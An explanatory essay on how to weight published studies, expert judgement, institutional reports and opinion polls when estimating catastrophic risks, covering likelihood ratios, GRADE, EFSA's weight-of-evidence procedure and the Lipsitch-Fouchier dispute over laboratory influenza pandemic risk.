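# Weighting Studies, Expert Judgement, Institutional Reports and Public Opinion in Catastrophic Risk Assessment

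## What is being assessed and what it means to weight evidence

A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that causes death or ruin on a very large scale. The usual examples are severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and very large volcanic eruptions, and some lists add abrupt climate change and accidents with new technologies. Governments and researchers try to estimate how likely such events are and how bad they would be, because someone has to decide how much to spend on preventing each one. They draw on published studies, expert judgement, institutional reports and public opinion polls. Weighting this evidence means deciding how much each item should change the estimate.

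No agreed threshold separates a disaster from a catastrophe. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale, and existential risk as the potential for human extinction. Neither definition specifies a number of deaths. Anyone comparing two estimates of "catastrophe" first has to check whether they refer to events of the same size.

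### Hazard, severity and probability

A hazard is an event or process that could cause harm. *Hazard*, an entry in the official terminology of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), defines it as any process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. The entry excludes armed conflict, and therefore nuclear war. Work on catastrophic risk needs the broader sense, which includes wars as well as viruses.

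In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) multiply a threat's probability by its expected severity, meaning the size of the harm, to get its risk. This is convenient but loses a lot of information. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a million deaths comes to a thousand expected deaths a year, the same as a certain loss of a thousand people every year, but hardly anyone would prepare for the two in the same way. Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2018), in the *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary*, list several such formulas and warn that none of them is the risk itself. One description on their list has three parts: the consequences, a measure of uncertainty about them (usually a probability), and the background knowledge behind both. Weighting evidence belongs to the third part, which includes a judgement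 of how strong that knowledge is.

Probability is commonly interpreted either as a frequency or as a degree of belief. A frequency is the fraction of times an event would occur if the same situation were repeated indefinitely. A degree of belief is how confident a person is that the event will occur, given what that person knows. Aven and colleagues make this second interpretation precise by comparing it to drawing from an urn. Someone who puts the chance of a pandemic at 5% is as unsure about it as about drawing a red ball at random from an urn in which 5% of the balls are red.

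Philosophers more often define degrees of belief using bets. In the standard version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, a person's degree of belief in an event is the price at which they would buy or sell a ticket that pays one unit if the event happens. This definition is hard to apply to catastrophes because the winner may have no use for the winnings. The entry mentions a man in Britain who, during the solar eclipse of August 1999, bet on the end of the world at a payout of a million pounds. The usual solution is to ask what price the person considers fair, whether or not anyone places the bet.

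The interpretation of probability matters here because humanity has never gone extinct, so there is no frequency of extinction to look up, as Rowe and Beard (2018) observe in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*. For that reason, most of the field treats probability as a degree of belief, although some people in public health still prefer frequencies. Beard and colleagues require anyone who states such a probability to give their reasons, so that others can challenge them.

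### Why the evidence is thin

Beard and colleagues quote the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that theories about the end of the world are "not amenable to experimental verification — at least not more than once". Catastrophic risks are hard to assess because researchers cannot run repeated trials, and for most hazards the past contains few cases or none.

A long period without a catastrophe can be weaker evidence of low risk than it looks. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the yearly chance of a nuclear war were a constant 1%, eighty years would pass without one about 45% of the time, compared with about 92% of the time if the yearly chance were 0.1%. Eighty years without a nuclear war therefore favour the lower figure over the higher by only about two to one, although the two figures differ tenfold.

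The record also leaves out the worst events, because if a past disaster had wiped out humanity or its ancestors, nobody would be here to count it. Researchers call this missing part of the record the "anthropic shadow". Models can fill some of the gap, but their estimates can vary widely. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the chance that laboratory research on influenza sets off a global pandemic, one by Lipsitch and Inglesby and the other by Fouchier. Both estimates use the same simple model, but they differ by a factor of more than ten million.

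Long horizons make forecasts harder to check. An assessor can check a forecast of tomorrow's rain within two days, but most people who make forecasts about this century will die before it ends. A forecast can also change the outcome. If people act on a warning, they may prevent the catastrophe, which would make the warning look like a false alarm.

### The sources and their qualities

A published study sets out a method and a result for others to examine. One example is *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008). *Probing the Improbable* is about other studies, and it tests its ideas on the risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Expert judgement is what specialists say they believe when asked, and it may go well beyond what they have published. Rowe and Beard give the example of surveys that ask artificial intelligence researchers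 for numerical probabilities.

An institutional report gathers such material under the name of an organisation, often at a government's request. In 2022 the United States Congress passed a law requiring an assessment of global catastrophic risk, with a report due within a year and another every ten years after that. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation RAND wrote one in response. An opinion poll asks a sample of the general public questions such as how likely they think a pandemic worse than Covid-19 is in the next ten years.

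These labels describe where a piece of evidence came from. Its quality depends on other factors. *Guidance on the use of the weight of evidence approach in scientific assessments* (Hardy, Benford and colleagues, 2017), the European Food Safety Authority's official procedure, defines two of them.

Reliability here means the extent to which information is correct, counting both systematic bias and random error. An estimate for an event that nobody has seen can't be checked against a known outcome, so the assessor has to judge how well the method guards against error. Ord and colleagues point out that an expert who calculates a tiny probability has calculated the probability of the event given that the argument is sound. If the chance of a flaw in the argument is far larger than the calculated probability, the figure is suspect.

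Relevance is how closely what a source measured matches the question. Hardy and colleagues define it as the contribution the evidence would make if it were fully reliable, which separates relevance from reliability. A careful count of laboratory-acquired infections may be an excellent measure of how often they occur, but its relevance to a global pandemic depends on everything that has to go wrong between such an infection and a pandemic.

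Hardy and colleagues also ask whether the pieces of evidence are consistent. But agreement between sources adds much weight only if they could have disagreed, which depends on their independence, the degree to which they rest on different data, models and people. The statistician I. J. Good (2003) argues in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence* that a juror should not treat the fact that the accused is on trial as further evidence of guilt, because the evidence presented at the trial overlaps with the reasons for putting him on trial. Likewise, a hazard's place on an official list adds little to the studies that got it onto the list.

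Calibration concerns sources that state probabilities. It is the agreement between those probabilities and how often the events occur. In *Learning from Experts* (2008), the test is a long-run one: of all the occasions on which a forecaster gave 30%, the event should follow on 30%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) has the same idea as an equation,

Pr(J = j | the expert reports p) = p_j,

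where J is the outcome and p is the expert's list of probabilities, one for each possible outcome. In words, once the expert has reported a probability for an outcome, that outcome has exactly the reported probability. It follows that when a calibrated expert calls something very unlikely, this is strong evidence that it is. The trouble is in finding out who is calibrated. To check whether a person's one-in-a-thousand forecasts come true one time in a thousand would take several thousand forecasts with known outcomes, and no one has such a record for catastrophes.

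### Weight as a likelihood ratio

Suppose a source raises an alarm. How far should that move an assessor? It depends on how probable the alarm was if the claim is true, compared with how probable it was if the claim is false. The first figure divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and the rule for using it is short:

final odds = initial odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99.

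The word "likelihood" causes confusion because it has two meanings. Aven and colleagues, like most people, use it to mean probability. In the narrower statistical sense, according to a University of Edinburgh page, the likelihood of a hypothesis measures how well it predicts what was observed, not the probability that the hypothesis is true.

Suppose a claim starts with a 1% probability of being true, and a source raises an alarm 80% of the time when such a claim is true and 20% of the time when it is false. An alarm multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 80/20, or 4. The odds rise from 1/99 to 4/99, which is a probability of about 3.9%. Counting cases gives the same result. Among 10,000 such claims, 100 are true and 9,900 are false. The source raises 80 alarms about the true claims and 1,980 about the false ones, so 80 of its 2,060 alarms are right, or about 3.9%.

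A second source raises an alarm 60% of the time when the claim is true and 50% of the time when it is false. Its ratio is 1.2, so its alarm raises the probability of the same claim from 1% to only about 1.2%. The alarm is weak evidence, even though the source catches more than half of the true cases, because the source raises alarms nearly as often when the claim is false. Silence from this source is also weaker evidence, lowering the probability to about 0.8%, compared with about 0.25% for silence from the first source.

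Even after an alarm from the good source, the claim is probably false because its starting probability was low. That starting probability is often the weakest part of the calculation. If it had been 10%, the same alarm would have raised it to about 31%. Beard and colleagues note that the initial probability hardly matters in most sciences because later evidence outweighs it, but evidence about existential risk is too sparse to do that.

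Good's name belongs to the next step. He worked with Alan Turing on the German naval Enigma cipher during the Second World War, and Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, defines weight as the logarithm of this ratio. (The general name for the ratio is the Bayes factor. Strictly, it is a likelihood ratio only when each hypothesis fixes exact probabilities for the evidence, a restriction that everyday usage ignores.) He credits Turing with using the idea in 1941 and the philosopher C. S. Peirce with coming very close to it in 1878. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so that weights behave like weights on a scale:

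initial log-odds + weight of evidence = final log-odds

Turing measured the weight of evidence in decibans, where the number of decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The first source's alarm carries about 6 decibans and the second's about 0.8. I. J. Good thought one deciban was about the smallest weight of evidence a person could perceive, which would put the second alarm just below that threshold.

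Weights can simply be added only when the sources are independent. Two independent alarms, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, have a combined ratio of 16, or about 12 decibans, which raises the probability of the claim from 1% to about 14%. If the second source merely copied the first, its alarm was certain once the first had sounded, so its ratio is 1, its weight is zero, and the probability stays at the 3.9% reached after the first alarm. Most real pairs of sources fall somewhere between these two cases, and it is easy to mistake a copied alarm for an independent one and arrive at 14% instead of 3.9%.

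A calibrated source can be trustworthy without being informative. If 1% of similar claims are true and a calibrated expert gives this one a 10% probability, the expert's report has a likelihood ratio of 11. A forecaster who answers 1% every time is also perfectly calibrated, but those answers have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they leave the estimate at 1%.

Evidence that favours the truth on average can still mislead in a particular case. Turing showed that when the total weight of evidence follows a normal distribution, as it roughly does when many small weights add up, its standard deviation in decibans is about three times the square root of its expected value. Good called this perhaps "the most terrifying theorem in mathematics". If the expected weight is 9 decibans in favour of the truth, enough to multiply the odds by about eight, the standard deviation is also about 9, so the evidence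 will favour the wrong hypothesis roughly one time in six.

The percentages in the two-source example are illustrative. An assessor could calculate them for a weather forecaster from a record of past alarms, but a source on catastrophes seldom has such a record, so the assessor has to estimate the percentages from the source's reliability and relevance. The two percentages are closer together when a source has low relevance, because a source that measured something else will give much the same answer whether the claim is true or false. The same is true of a source whose method produces alarms regardless. Whether experts have the ratio of 4 and the public the ratio of 1.2 is an empirical question that the arithmetic doesn't settle.

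### The hazard and the response

An assessor has to assess both the hazard and the response, meaning what people and governments do about the hazard. The response carries its own risk, because measures can fail or have side effects. Aven and colleagues list "panic communication" among their examples of hazards. The hazard and the response are hard to separate, since most estimates of a hazard include a guess about the response. Beard and colleagues generally assume "business as usual", meaning that people keep working to reduce the risk about as hard as they did at the time of the assessment. A probability based on this assumption is not an estimate of the risk under a new policy.

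Public opinion bears on both objects of assessment, and it can be used in three ways. As evidence about the hazard, a poll in which most adults expect a pandemic has only the weight of its likelihood ratio, which depends on how much less likely that result would be if the risk were low. As data on behaviour, polling may help to predict how many people would stay at home or accept a vaccine, whether or not their fears are accurate. As a statement of values, it records which losses people most want to avoid and what they would give up to avoid them. In Good's account, the weight of evidence depends on probabilities alone, and such preferences enter when someone has to decide what to do.

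## Sorting the evidence and setting the weights

Working out a likelihood ratio for every source is slow, and for catastrophes much of it is guesswork. Assessors often sort sources into evidence tiers instead, and give every source in a tier the same rank or weight. Any peer-reviewed study might then count for more than any expert survey, and any expert survey for more than any opinion poll. Tiers are quick to use, and an outsider can check whether the assessor stuck to them. They also fix the weights before anyone has seen which way the evidence points, which makes it harder to adjust the weights to suit an answer.

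Weights can greatly affect a combined estimate even when there is little basis for them. Aird (2020) compiled a database of published estimates of existential risk, and one copy of it has a column headed "Subjective Quality Weighting". Among the estimates of total risk, a survey taken at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk has a weight of 10, the forecasting site Metaculus has 3, and individual authors have 1 each. Eight of these estimates have both a weight and a figure that converts to a risk per century, and they range from about 1% to 51%. Their plain average is 18.2% and their weighted average is 17.5%, but swapping the weights of the conference survey and Metaculus would lower the weighted average to 10.4%. Knowing only that one source is a conference survey and the other a forecasting site isn't enough to decide which should have the higher weight.

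The eight estimates are also answers to different questions. The astronomer Martin Rees put the odds that our present civilization survives this century at no better than even, while Metaculus users forecast whether any humans would be alive in 2100. Weighting the estimates by quality can't correct for this difference, or for the overlap that Aird warns about, since many of the estimators had probably seen each other's figures.

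### Assemble, weigh, integrate

The European Food Safety Authority's procedure, as described by Hardy and colleagues, starts from the question instead of the source. Assessors split a broad question into narrower ones until evidence could answer each of them. They then work upwards from the narrowest questions, assembling, weighing and integrating the evidence for each.

Assembling the evidence means searching for it, choosing what to include and grouping it into "lines of evidence" of similar type. Standalone lines each offer an answer by themselves. Magnetic records and old reports of auroras, for instance, could each be used to estimate how often severe solar storms occur. Complementary lines answer the question only in combination. To estimate how often a storm will black out a continent, an assessor needs to know both how frequent storms are and how fragile power grids are, and an excellent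 record of storms doesn't make up for missing evidence about the grids. Assessors also list what they left out, so that they can check later whether it would have changed the answer.

For weighing, Hardy and colleagues describe four families of methods:

- best professional judgement, in which experts discuss the evidence and reach a view;
- causal criteria, such as the checklist that epidemiologists use to decide whether one thing causes another;
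- rating schemes, which grade evidence by set rules;
- quantification, which includes meta-analysis, the statistical combination of several studies.

They advise trying quantification first, because it is generally more rigorous, and then using the other methods for whatever it leaves out, which can be important. For example, an ordinary meta-analysis detects unreliability only when it shows up in the scatter of the data, so studies that share the same bias will look reliable.

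Integrating the evidence requires a model of how the lines of evidence fit together and where they depend on each other, though a flow chart may be enough. A well-defined question has one correct answer, so conflicting evidence needs an explanation. Hardy and colleagues tell assessors not to simply assume that the odd item out is unreliable. The items may have measured different things, or the question may combine two questions. The conclusion should give the range of possible answers and the probability of each. If the assessors can't quantify these probabilities at all, each could be anywhere between 0% and 100%, and they should consider whether the evidence supports any conclusion.

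This procedure has no tier for institutional reports. Ideally, assessors review the evidence behind an earlier assessment instead of counting its verdict as evidence, although they may rely on the verdict when time is short. However, one established practice at the Authority amounts to an extreme tier system. Assessments of chemicals in food often put all the weight on the single study that gives consumers the most protection. This is a sensible way to set a safe dose but not to estimate the probability of a pandemic, because the most alarming study gives a cautious figure, which isn't necessarily a likely one.

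### Starting ranks in medicine

Medicine relies more on ranking evidence by type of study. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) rates a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low certainty. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simplified version in which randomised controlled trials, where chance decides who gets the treatment, start at high. Studies without randomisation start at low, because the people who get a treatment may differ from those who don't in ways that statistical adjustment misses.

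Reviewers then adjust the starting rank. *Non-randomised evaluations of strategies to increase participant retention in randomised controlled trials*, a review that applied GRADE, lists five reasons to move evidence down: risk of bias, imprecision, inconsistency between studies, indirectness (a poor fit between the evidence and the question) and the likelihood that unwelcome results went unpublished. Reviewers can move evidence up if the effect is large, if a bigger dose produces a bigger effect, or if the plausible biases would have hidden the effect.

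These adjustments involve more discretion than the four levels suggest. Of the reviews that Guyatt and colleagues compare, one classed a study as having a high risk of bias after a single bad mark, another required two out of seven, and another three out of eight. The right threshold depends on how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias, and they concede that nobody knows this and probably nobody ever will.

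A study's starting rank can change with the question. Guyatt and colleagues discuss a study of more than 97,000 people who had outpatient colonoscopies. It had no control group, which normally means a rating of very low. Within 30 days, 1.64 per 1,000 people had intestinal bleeding and 0.85 per 1,000 had a perforation. Hardly anyone suffers a perforated bowel in a given month without a colonoscopy, so a control group would have had almost no cases, and the study gives high-certainty evidence about these harms. The same design would be nearly worthless for finding out whether colonoscopies prevent cancer deaths.

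*Core GRADE 1* describes GRADE as a system for comparing alternative kinds of care for individual patients. Applied to catastrophes, it gives almost every hazard the same grade. Randomised trials of catastrophes are impossible, so all the evidence starts at low certainty. Most of it is then rated down for indirectness, because it comes from models, other species or smaller events, and much of it is rated down again for imprecision. Counts of asteroids and guesses about nanotechnology could both end up rated very low. Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) generally reserve strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty, so nearly all recommendations about catastrophes would be conditional.

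A scale that rates all this evidence as poor doesn't help an assessor decide which source to believe more, even though the rating might be fair. The reasons for raising or lowering a rating apply to catastrophes much better than the starting ranks do. The frequency of large asteroid impacts, like the rate of perforations, is found by counting, without a control group.

### Rating the methods used for catastrophes

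Beard and colleagues compared methods specifically for existential risk. They collected 67 probability claims from 66 sources, covering 13 kinds of hazard, and rated ten methods for making such claims on rigour, uncertainty, accessibility and utility. Rigour is how well a method uses the limited evidence. Uncertainty is how well it handles doubt, including whether it lets assessors state how unsure they are. Accessibility is whether a small research group could apply it, and utility is whether the results are credible and help with decisions. The ratings are informal, on a four-point scale from very low to high, with some falling between two points.

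| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments, such as reasoning from humanity's place in its own history | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation from past events and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees (diagrams of how failures combine) | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks (diagrams of events that depend on each other) | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
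| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Expert surveys with averaged answers | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighting people by past accuracy, peer ratings or consistency | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured expert elicitation | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

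No method comes out best on all four criteria, and Beard and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose whichever method suits their circumstances. That is good advice for people about to produce an estimate, but for someone weighing a finished estimate, it no longer matters how hard the estimate was to make. Without the accessibility column, adapting a large scientific model ranks first or joint first on the other three criteria.

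Even so, such models don't automatically belong in the top tier. Most large models, including the climate models behind the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports, weren't designed for catastrophes, so their catastrophic results are outliers that might be real warnings or faults in the model. The high ratings are for work done well, and Beard and colleagues stress that people can use any of these methods badly. One of their examples is Martin Hellman's estimate of the chance of nuclear war. Hellman multiplied the probabilities of four events in sequence, which is a clear enough method, but he openly selected his evidence to avoid looking alarmist.

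Baum (2020) replied in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* that quick, simple calculations are tempting and their flaws are easy to overlook. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) responded in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepting that there is a trade-off between rigour and accessibility but arguing that the field could easily improve on both. Baum also observed that decision-makers often care less about the number than about the analysis behind it. If so, a report that gives them only a number and its evidence tier leaves out the analysis they would use.

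Ranking methods also partly ranks hazards, because some hazards leave evidence that others don't. Asteroids leave craters and pandemics leave death records, but a new technology has no record to extrapolate from. In the review by Beard and colleagues, 45% of the sources relied at least partly on opinion, as did every source on artificial intelligence. An assessor who gives opinion little weight will therefore learn little about such hazards, but that doesn't show that they are improbable. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, found that people in risk management often choose a method implicitly or without a clear justification.

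### Ranking by precedent

A contributor to an online forum for effective altruists proposed ranking hazards by what the evidence shows instead of how it was produced. The top rank contains hazards that have wiped out many species at once, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. The second contains hazards that have wiped out a single species, such as infectious disease. The third is for precedents for the collapse of a society, and the fourth is for precedents for enormous numbers of deaths in a short time. The last two ranks are for hazards without precedent, with nuclear war in the higher one because its mechanism is clear and artificial general intelligence in the lower one because its mechanism is unclear. The contributor concluded that planetary defence and supervolcanoes should get more resources, and nuclear war and AI safety fewer.

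The ranking separates asteroids from nanotechnology, which GRADE might not. But it measures only how sure we can be that a hazard is *able* to cause extinction, and an assessor also needs to know how likely it is to do so soon. An asteroid ended the age of the dinosaurs about 66 million years ago. One such impact in 66 million years is roughly 1.5 in a million per century, so the record that puts asteroids at the top of the ranking is also good evidence that the risk is tiny. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, as Aird records them, put the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential) by 2120 at about one in a million from asteroids and comets and about one in 30 from engineered pandemics.

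The contributor left out expert opinion and the estimates of superforecasters, people chosen for their record of accurate forecasts. The contributor reasoned that experts and superforecasters should already be using this ranking to weigh the evidence, so their opinions are outputs of the process rather than inputs.

If an astronomer's opinion rests only on the crater record, it adds no new evidence for an assessor who has already counted the craters.

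But experts usually know things that aren't on the assessor's list, such as failed experiments that nobody published. Many assessors also can't read the technical evidence without help. The argument also depends on what experts *should* do. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* summarises a 2022 tournament in which the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups either had different evidence or weighed it differently, so an assessor can't assume that the weighing is finished.

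Beard and colleagues describe how David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people. The specialists disputed that this could ever happen. Manheim pressed them for a fundamental reason why it couldn't and had them work out what properties such a disease would need. They then gave useful answers with a fair amount of agreement, and only one still called the event impossible, arguing that public health measures would always stop it. Their first answers hadn't weighed the evidence at all, which counts against taking expert opinion at face value. But the case also shows that a good procedure can get information out of experts that no ranking of precedents contains.

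The argument would also make the ranking unnecessary, because if experts really had weighed all the evidence correctly, an assessor could simply ask them. An assessor needs to find out how much an expert's opinion adds to the evidence already counted. That depends on how independent the opinion is of that evidence, which varies from one expert to the next.

### Objections to fixed hierarchies

Fixed hierarchies are disputed even within medicine. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga argues for abandoning them, including the more sophisticated recent ones. Evidence can be good or bad in many ways, and a ranking by study design reflects only a few, so a small, sloppy trial can start above a large and careful study without randomisation. Nancy Cartwright, another philosopher, argues that people infer too much from trials. A good trial can show that a treatment worked for the people in it, but whether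 it will work elsewhere depends on whether the conditions that helped it are present there too, which the trial alone can't show. Her objection is especially serious for catastrophes, where nearly all the evidence comes from smaller disasters, earlier centuries or other species.

Defenders can reply that GRADE is no longer a fixed hierarchy. Its starting rank is a default that can be overruled, as the colonoscopy study shows, and its rule on indirectness covers Cartwright's worry. This answers much of the objection, but the default still matters because reviewers have to give reasons only when they depart from it.

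Another reply is that a rule protects against wishful thinking, because assessors who are free to weigh each item as they like can always find a reason to discount the inconvenient ones. A rule only partly prevents this, since reviewers can still choose how many poor ratings it takes to call a study bad. One reader who wrote to the *BMJ* about *Why Core GRADE is needed*, by Guyatt, Hultcrantz and colleagues (2025), complained that people often use GRADE to lend credibility to flawed clinical studies. Assessors can keep most of the protection without the hierarchy by writing down, before they look at the results, what will count as reliable and relevant to the question.

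### The same sources, three questions

The ranks below compare the four sources side by side to show the case against a single ranking. Each rank is a judgement about a typical example of that source, so a bad study can easily rank below a good panel of experts.

| Source | How often do severe solar storms occur? | Could a new technology kill a million people? | Will residents obey an evacuation order? |
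|---|---|---|---|
| Published studies | 1st: long records of smaller storms | 2nd: tests of separate steps, no complete case | 2nd: counts of who left in other places |
| Expert judgement | 2nd: helps to choose between statistical models | 1st: unpublished knowledge and reasoning about mechanisms | 3rd: experience of running evacuations |
| Institutional reports | 3rd: mostly restate the studies | 3rd: mostly restate the experts | 4th: often assume that people will comply |
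| Public opinion polls | 4th: the public has no separate evidence | 4th: few people know the technology | 1st: residents know their own plans and limits |

For solar storms, published studies come first because the question is how often the storms occur and there are data on that, though the studies aren't necessarily precise. Beard and colleagues report that Jeffrey Love compared his own estimate with Pete Riley's for storms like the Carrington event, the great magnetic storm of 1859. Love could conclude only that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely". A poll on the same question would mostly reflect how recently solar storms had been in the news.

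Experts rank first on the new technology largely because the other sources are so weak. Beard and colleagues note that Granger Morgan, a specialist in using expert judgement for policy, warns against relying on it for highly ambiguous phenomena, where there may be no reliable expertise to consult. Even the best available source can deserve a weight close to zero. A likelihood ratio shows this, but a ranking doesn't because it only compares the sources with each other.

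The poll moves from last to first for the evacuation because the question is now about what the residents will do. They know whether they have a car, a sick parent or a dog that the shelter won't take. People don't always do what they say they will, so an assessor needs studies that compare the two before using the poll to estimate a compliance rate. If the town has had a recent evacuation, the record of who left would probably be better evidence than either the poll or the studies.

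### Judging each item before weighting it

An assessor who can't rely on tiers can still work in a fixed order. The assessor first defines the question, including the event, its size, the place and the period, then judges each item's relevance, reliability and independence, as far as possible before looking at what it found. Only then does the assessor assign a weight.

Take a town below a volcano, with invented figures. The question is whether at least 80% of residents would leave within a day of an order, and the assessor starts at 50%. There are four items of evidence:

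- In a poll, 85% of residents say they would leave. It asked the right people about the right event, but people overstate their readiness to go. The assessor thinks a result this high has a 70% chance of appearing if the claim is true and 35% if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 2.
- A published study counted departures from a similar town and found that only 60% left. It measured behaviour, but somewhere else. The assessor puts the chance of such a result at 20% if the claim is true and 50% if it is false, a ratio of 0.4.
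- The official emergency plan assumes that 90% will leave. The planners took the poll and rounded it up, so the plan adds nothing and its ratio is 1.
- A local emergency manager who has run two evacuations expects more than 80% to go. She has also read the poll, so the assessor lowers the ratio for her opinion from 2 to 1.5.

The ratios multiply to 1.2, which raises the probability from 50% to about 55%. A tier system that ranked official documents highest would have started from the plan's 90%, even though that was the only figure with no evidence of its own.

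Hardy and colleagues recommend leaving out individual items to see how much the conclusion depends on them. Here, dropping the study of the other town raises the answer from 55% to 75%, a bigger change than dropping any other item would cause. The assessor should therefore find out how similar the two towns are before spending money on another poll. It also helps to report the strength of the evidence separately from the probability, as the IPCC does, because an estimate of 55% reached by weighing four items has more evidence behind it than a first guess of 55%.

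## Grading published studies of events that have rarely or never happened

Before a journal publishes a study, its editor usually sends the manuscript to a few specialists in the field. These peer reviewers judge whether the method suits the question, whether the conclusions follow from the results and whether the study overlooks earlier work. They seldom redo the calculations or ask for the raw data, so peer review checks the argument as written, which is useful but less so than checking whether the answer is right.

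Ord and colleagues cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. Journals retract only about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical model estimates that they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all papers were scrutinised as closely as those in top journals. Even that is a minimum for the rate of serious flaws, because papers aren't retracted for mistakes that nobody has noticed.

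### Reaching a probability without a past case

Some studies fit a curve to the sizes of past events and use it to estimate how often much larger ones should occur. Beard and colleagues note that Pete Riley assumed a power law for solar flares, under which each doubling in size makes an event rarer by the same factor. Bagus assumed an exponential distribution for deaths in influenza pandemics, under which each extra million deaths makes a pandemic rarer by the same factor.

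The choice of curve can matter more than the data. Suppose storms of size 1 or more occur once in 10 years, and storms of size 2 or more once in 40. A power law through those two points predicts a storm of size 10 or more once in 1,000 years. An exponential curve through the same points predicts one about once in 2.6 million years. Both curves fit the record perfectly, so a study that extrapolates this far needs a physical reason for choosing its curve.

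Extrapolation also assumes that the conditions that produced the historical record still hold. David Manheim, whom Beard and colleagues cite, thinks that air travel, megacities and factory farming may have made pandemics more likely than history suggests.

When an event has no smaller versions to extrapolate from, a study can estimate its probability by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that would lead to it. Each step's probability must be estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose a main pump and its backup each fail 1% of the time. The chance of losing both is one in 10,000 only if the failures are independent. If half of each pump's failures come from floods that stop both pumps, the chance is at least 0.5%, which is 50 times higher. A study that multiplies steps can also exaggerate uncertainty if it sets its range by combining the highest values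 for every step and then the lowest, because the true values are unlikely to all be at the same extreme.

A third method is to adapt a large existing model, for example by running an influenza model with a strain as deadly as that of 1918. Some authors don't rerun the model and instead adjust its output where they believe it is wrong. An assessor should grade that adjustment as the author's opinion.

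### The rule of three

When a record contains no events at all, statisticians have a shortcut called the rule of three. If an event hasn't happened in *n* independent trials, the upper 95% bound on its probability per trial is about 3/*n*. The bound is the probability *p* at which a clear record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Eighty years without a nuclear war put a loose upper limit of 3/80, or about 3.75%, on the yearly chance of one. At that rate, the chance of a nuclear war within a century would be about 98%, so this record alone can't rule out near certainty. It also can't rule out a yearly chance of one in a million.

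The rule fails if the yearly chance of the event has changed. For nuclear war it surely has, since arsenals, alliances and warning systems have all changed since the 1950s. The rule also fails if events can go unrecorded. For example, laboratory workers don't always notice that they have caught an infection at work, and laboratories don't always report the infections that are noticed.

### The influenza dispute

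In 2012 the virologist Ron Fouchier and his colleagues at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam published experiments in which H5N1 bird flu became able to spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers use ferrets because they get many of the same symptoms as people. In October 2014 the United States government paused its funding for such work. That December, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the risk with a two-step chain:

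P(pandemic) = P(a worker becomes infected) × P(the infection spreads worldwide)

The figure for the first step comes from reports to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) of 4 infections in high-containment laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year. The figure for the second, 5% to 60%, comes from published models of how influenza spreads. Multiplying the two gives between 0.01% and 0.1% per laboratory per year.

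When Lipsitch presented these figures at a symposium, Fouchier replied that he preferred "no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense" (Rozell, 2015, *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research*). A month later, Fouchier published his own estimate in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015). He used the same two steps and the same CDC reports, and concluded that a worker in his laboratory would catch the virus and pass it on less than once in 33 billion years.

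The two estimates of risk per laboratory-year differ by a factor of about 40 million. Fouchier reached his lower estimate by applying eight reductions. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) directly challenged some of these in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*.

| Fouchier's change | Reduces the risk by | His basis | Reply or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting only infections with viruses | 4 | None of the reported infections was viral | Zero cases don't prove a rate this low |
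| Counting per worker, with 10 workers | 3.4 | The average registered laboratory had 34 | People with access spend very different amounts of time there |
| Better containment | 10 | Assumption | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinating staff | 2.9 | 65% efficacy in the general population | The CDC rate already includes many vaccinated workers |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | 80% efficacy | Someone has to notice the exposure |
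| Infected staff shed less virus | 100 | Assumption, citing clinical studies | 5 to 8 is more realistic, if the treatment works |
| Quarantine | 100 | Contacts fall from about 100 to one or none | No data, and someone has to notice |
| The virus is adapted to ferrets | 2 | It spread less well than ordinary flu | It may still spread well in people |

Researchers have measured the efficacy of the vaccine and the drug in people, but that efficacy accounts for a factor of only about 14. Containment, reduced shedding, quarantine and adaptation to ferrets account for a factor of 200,000, and Fouchier had no direct measurements of any of them in laboratory accidents.

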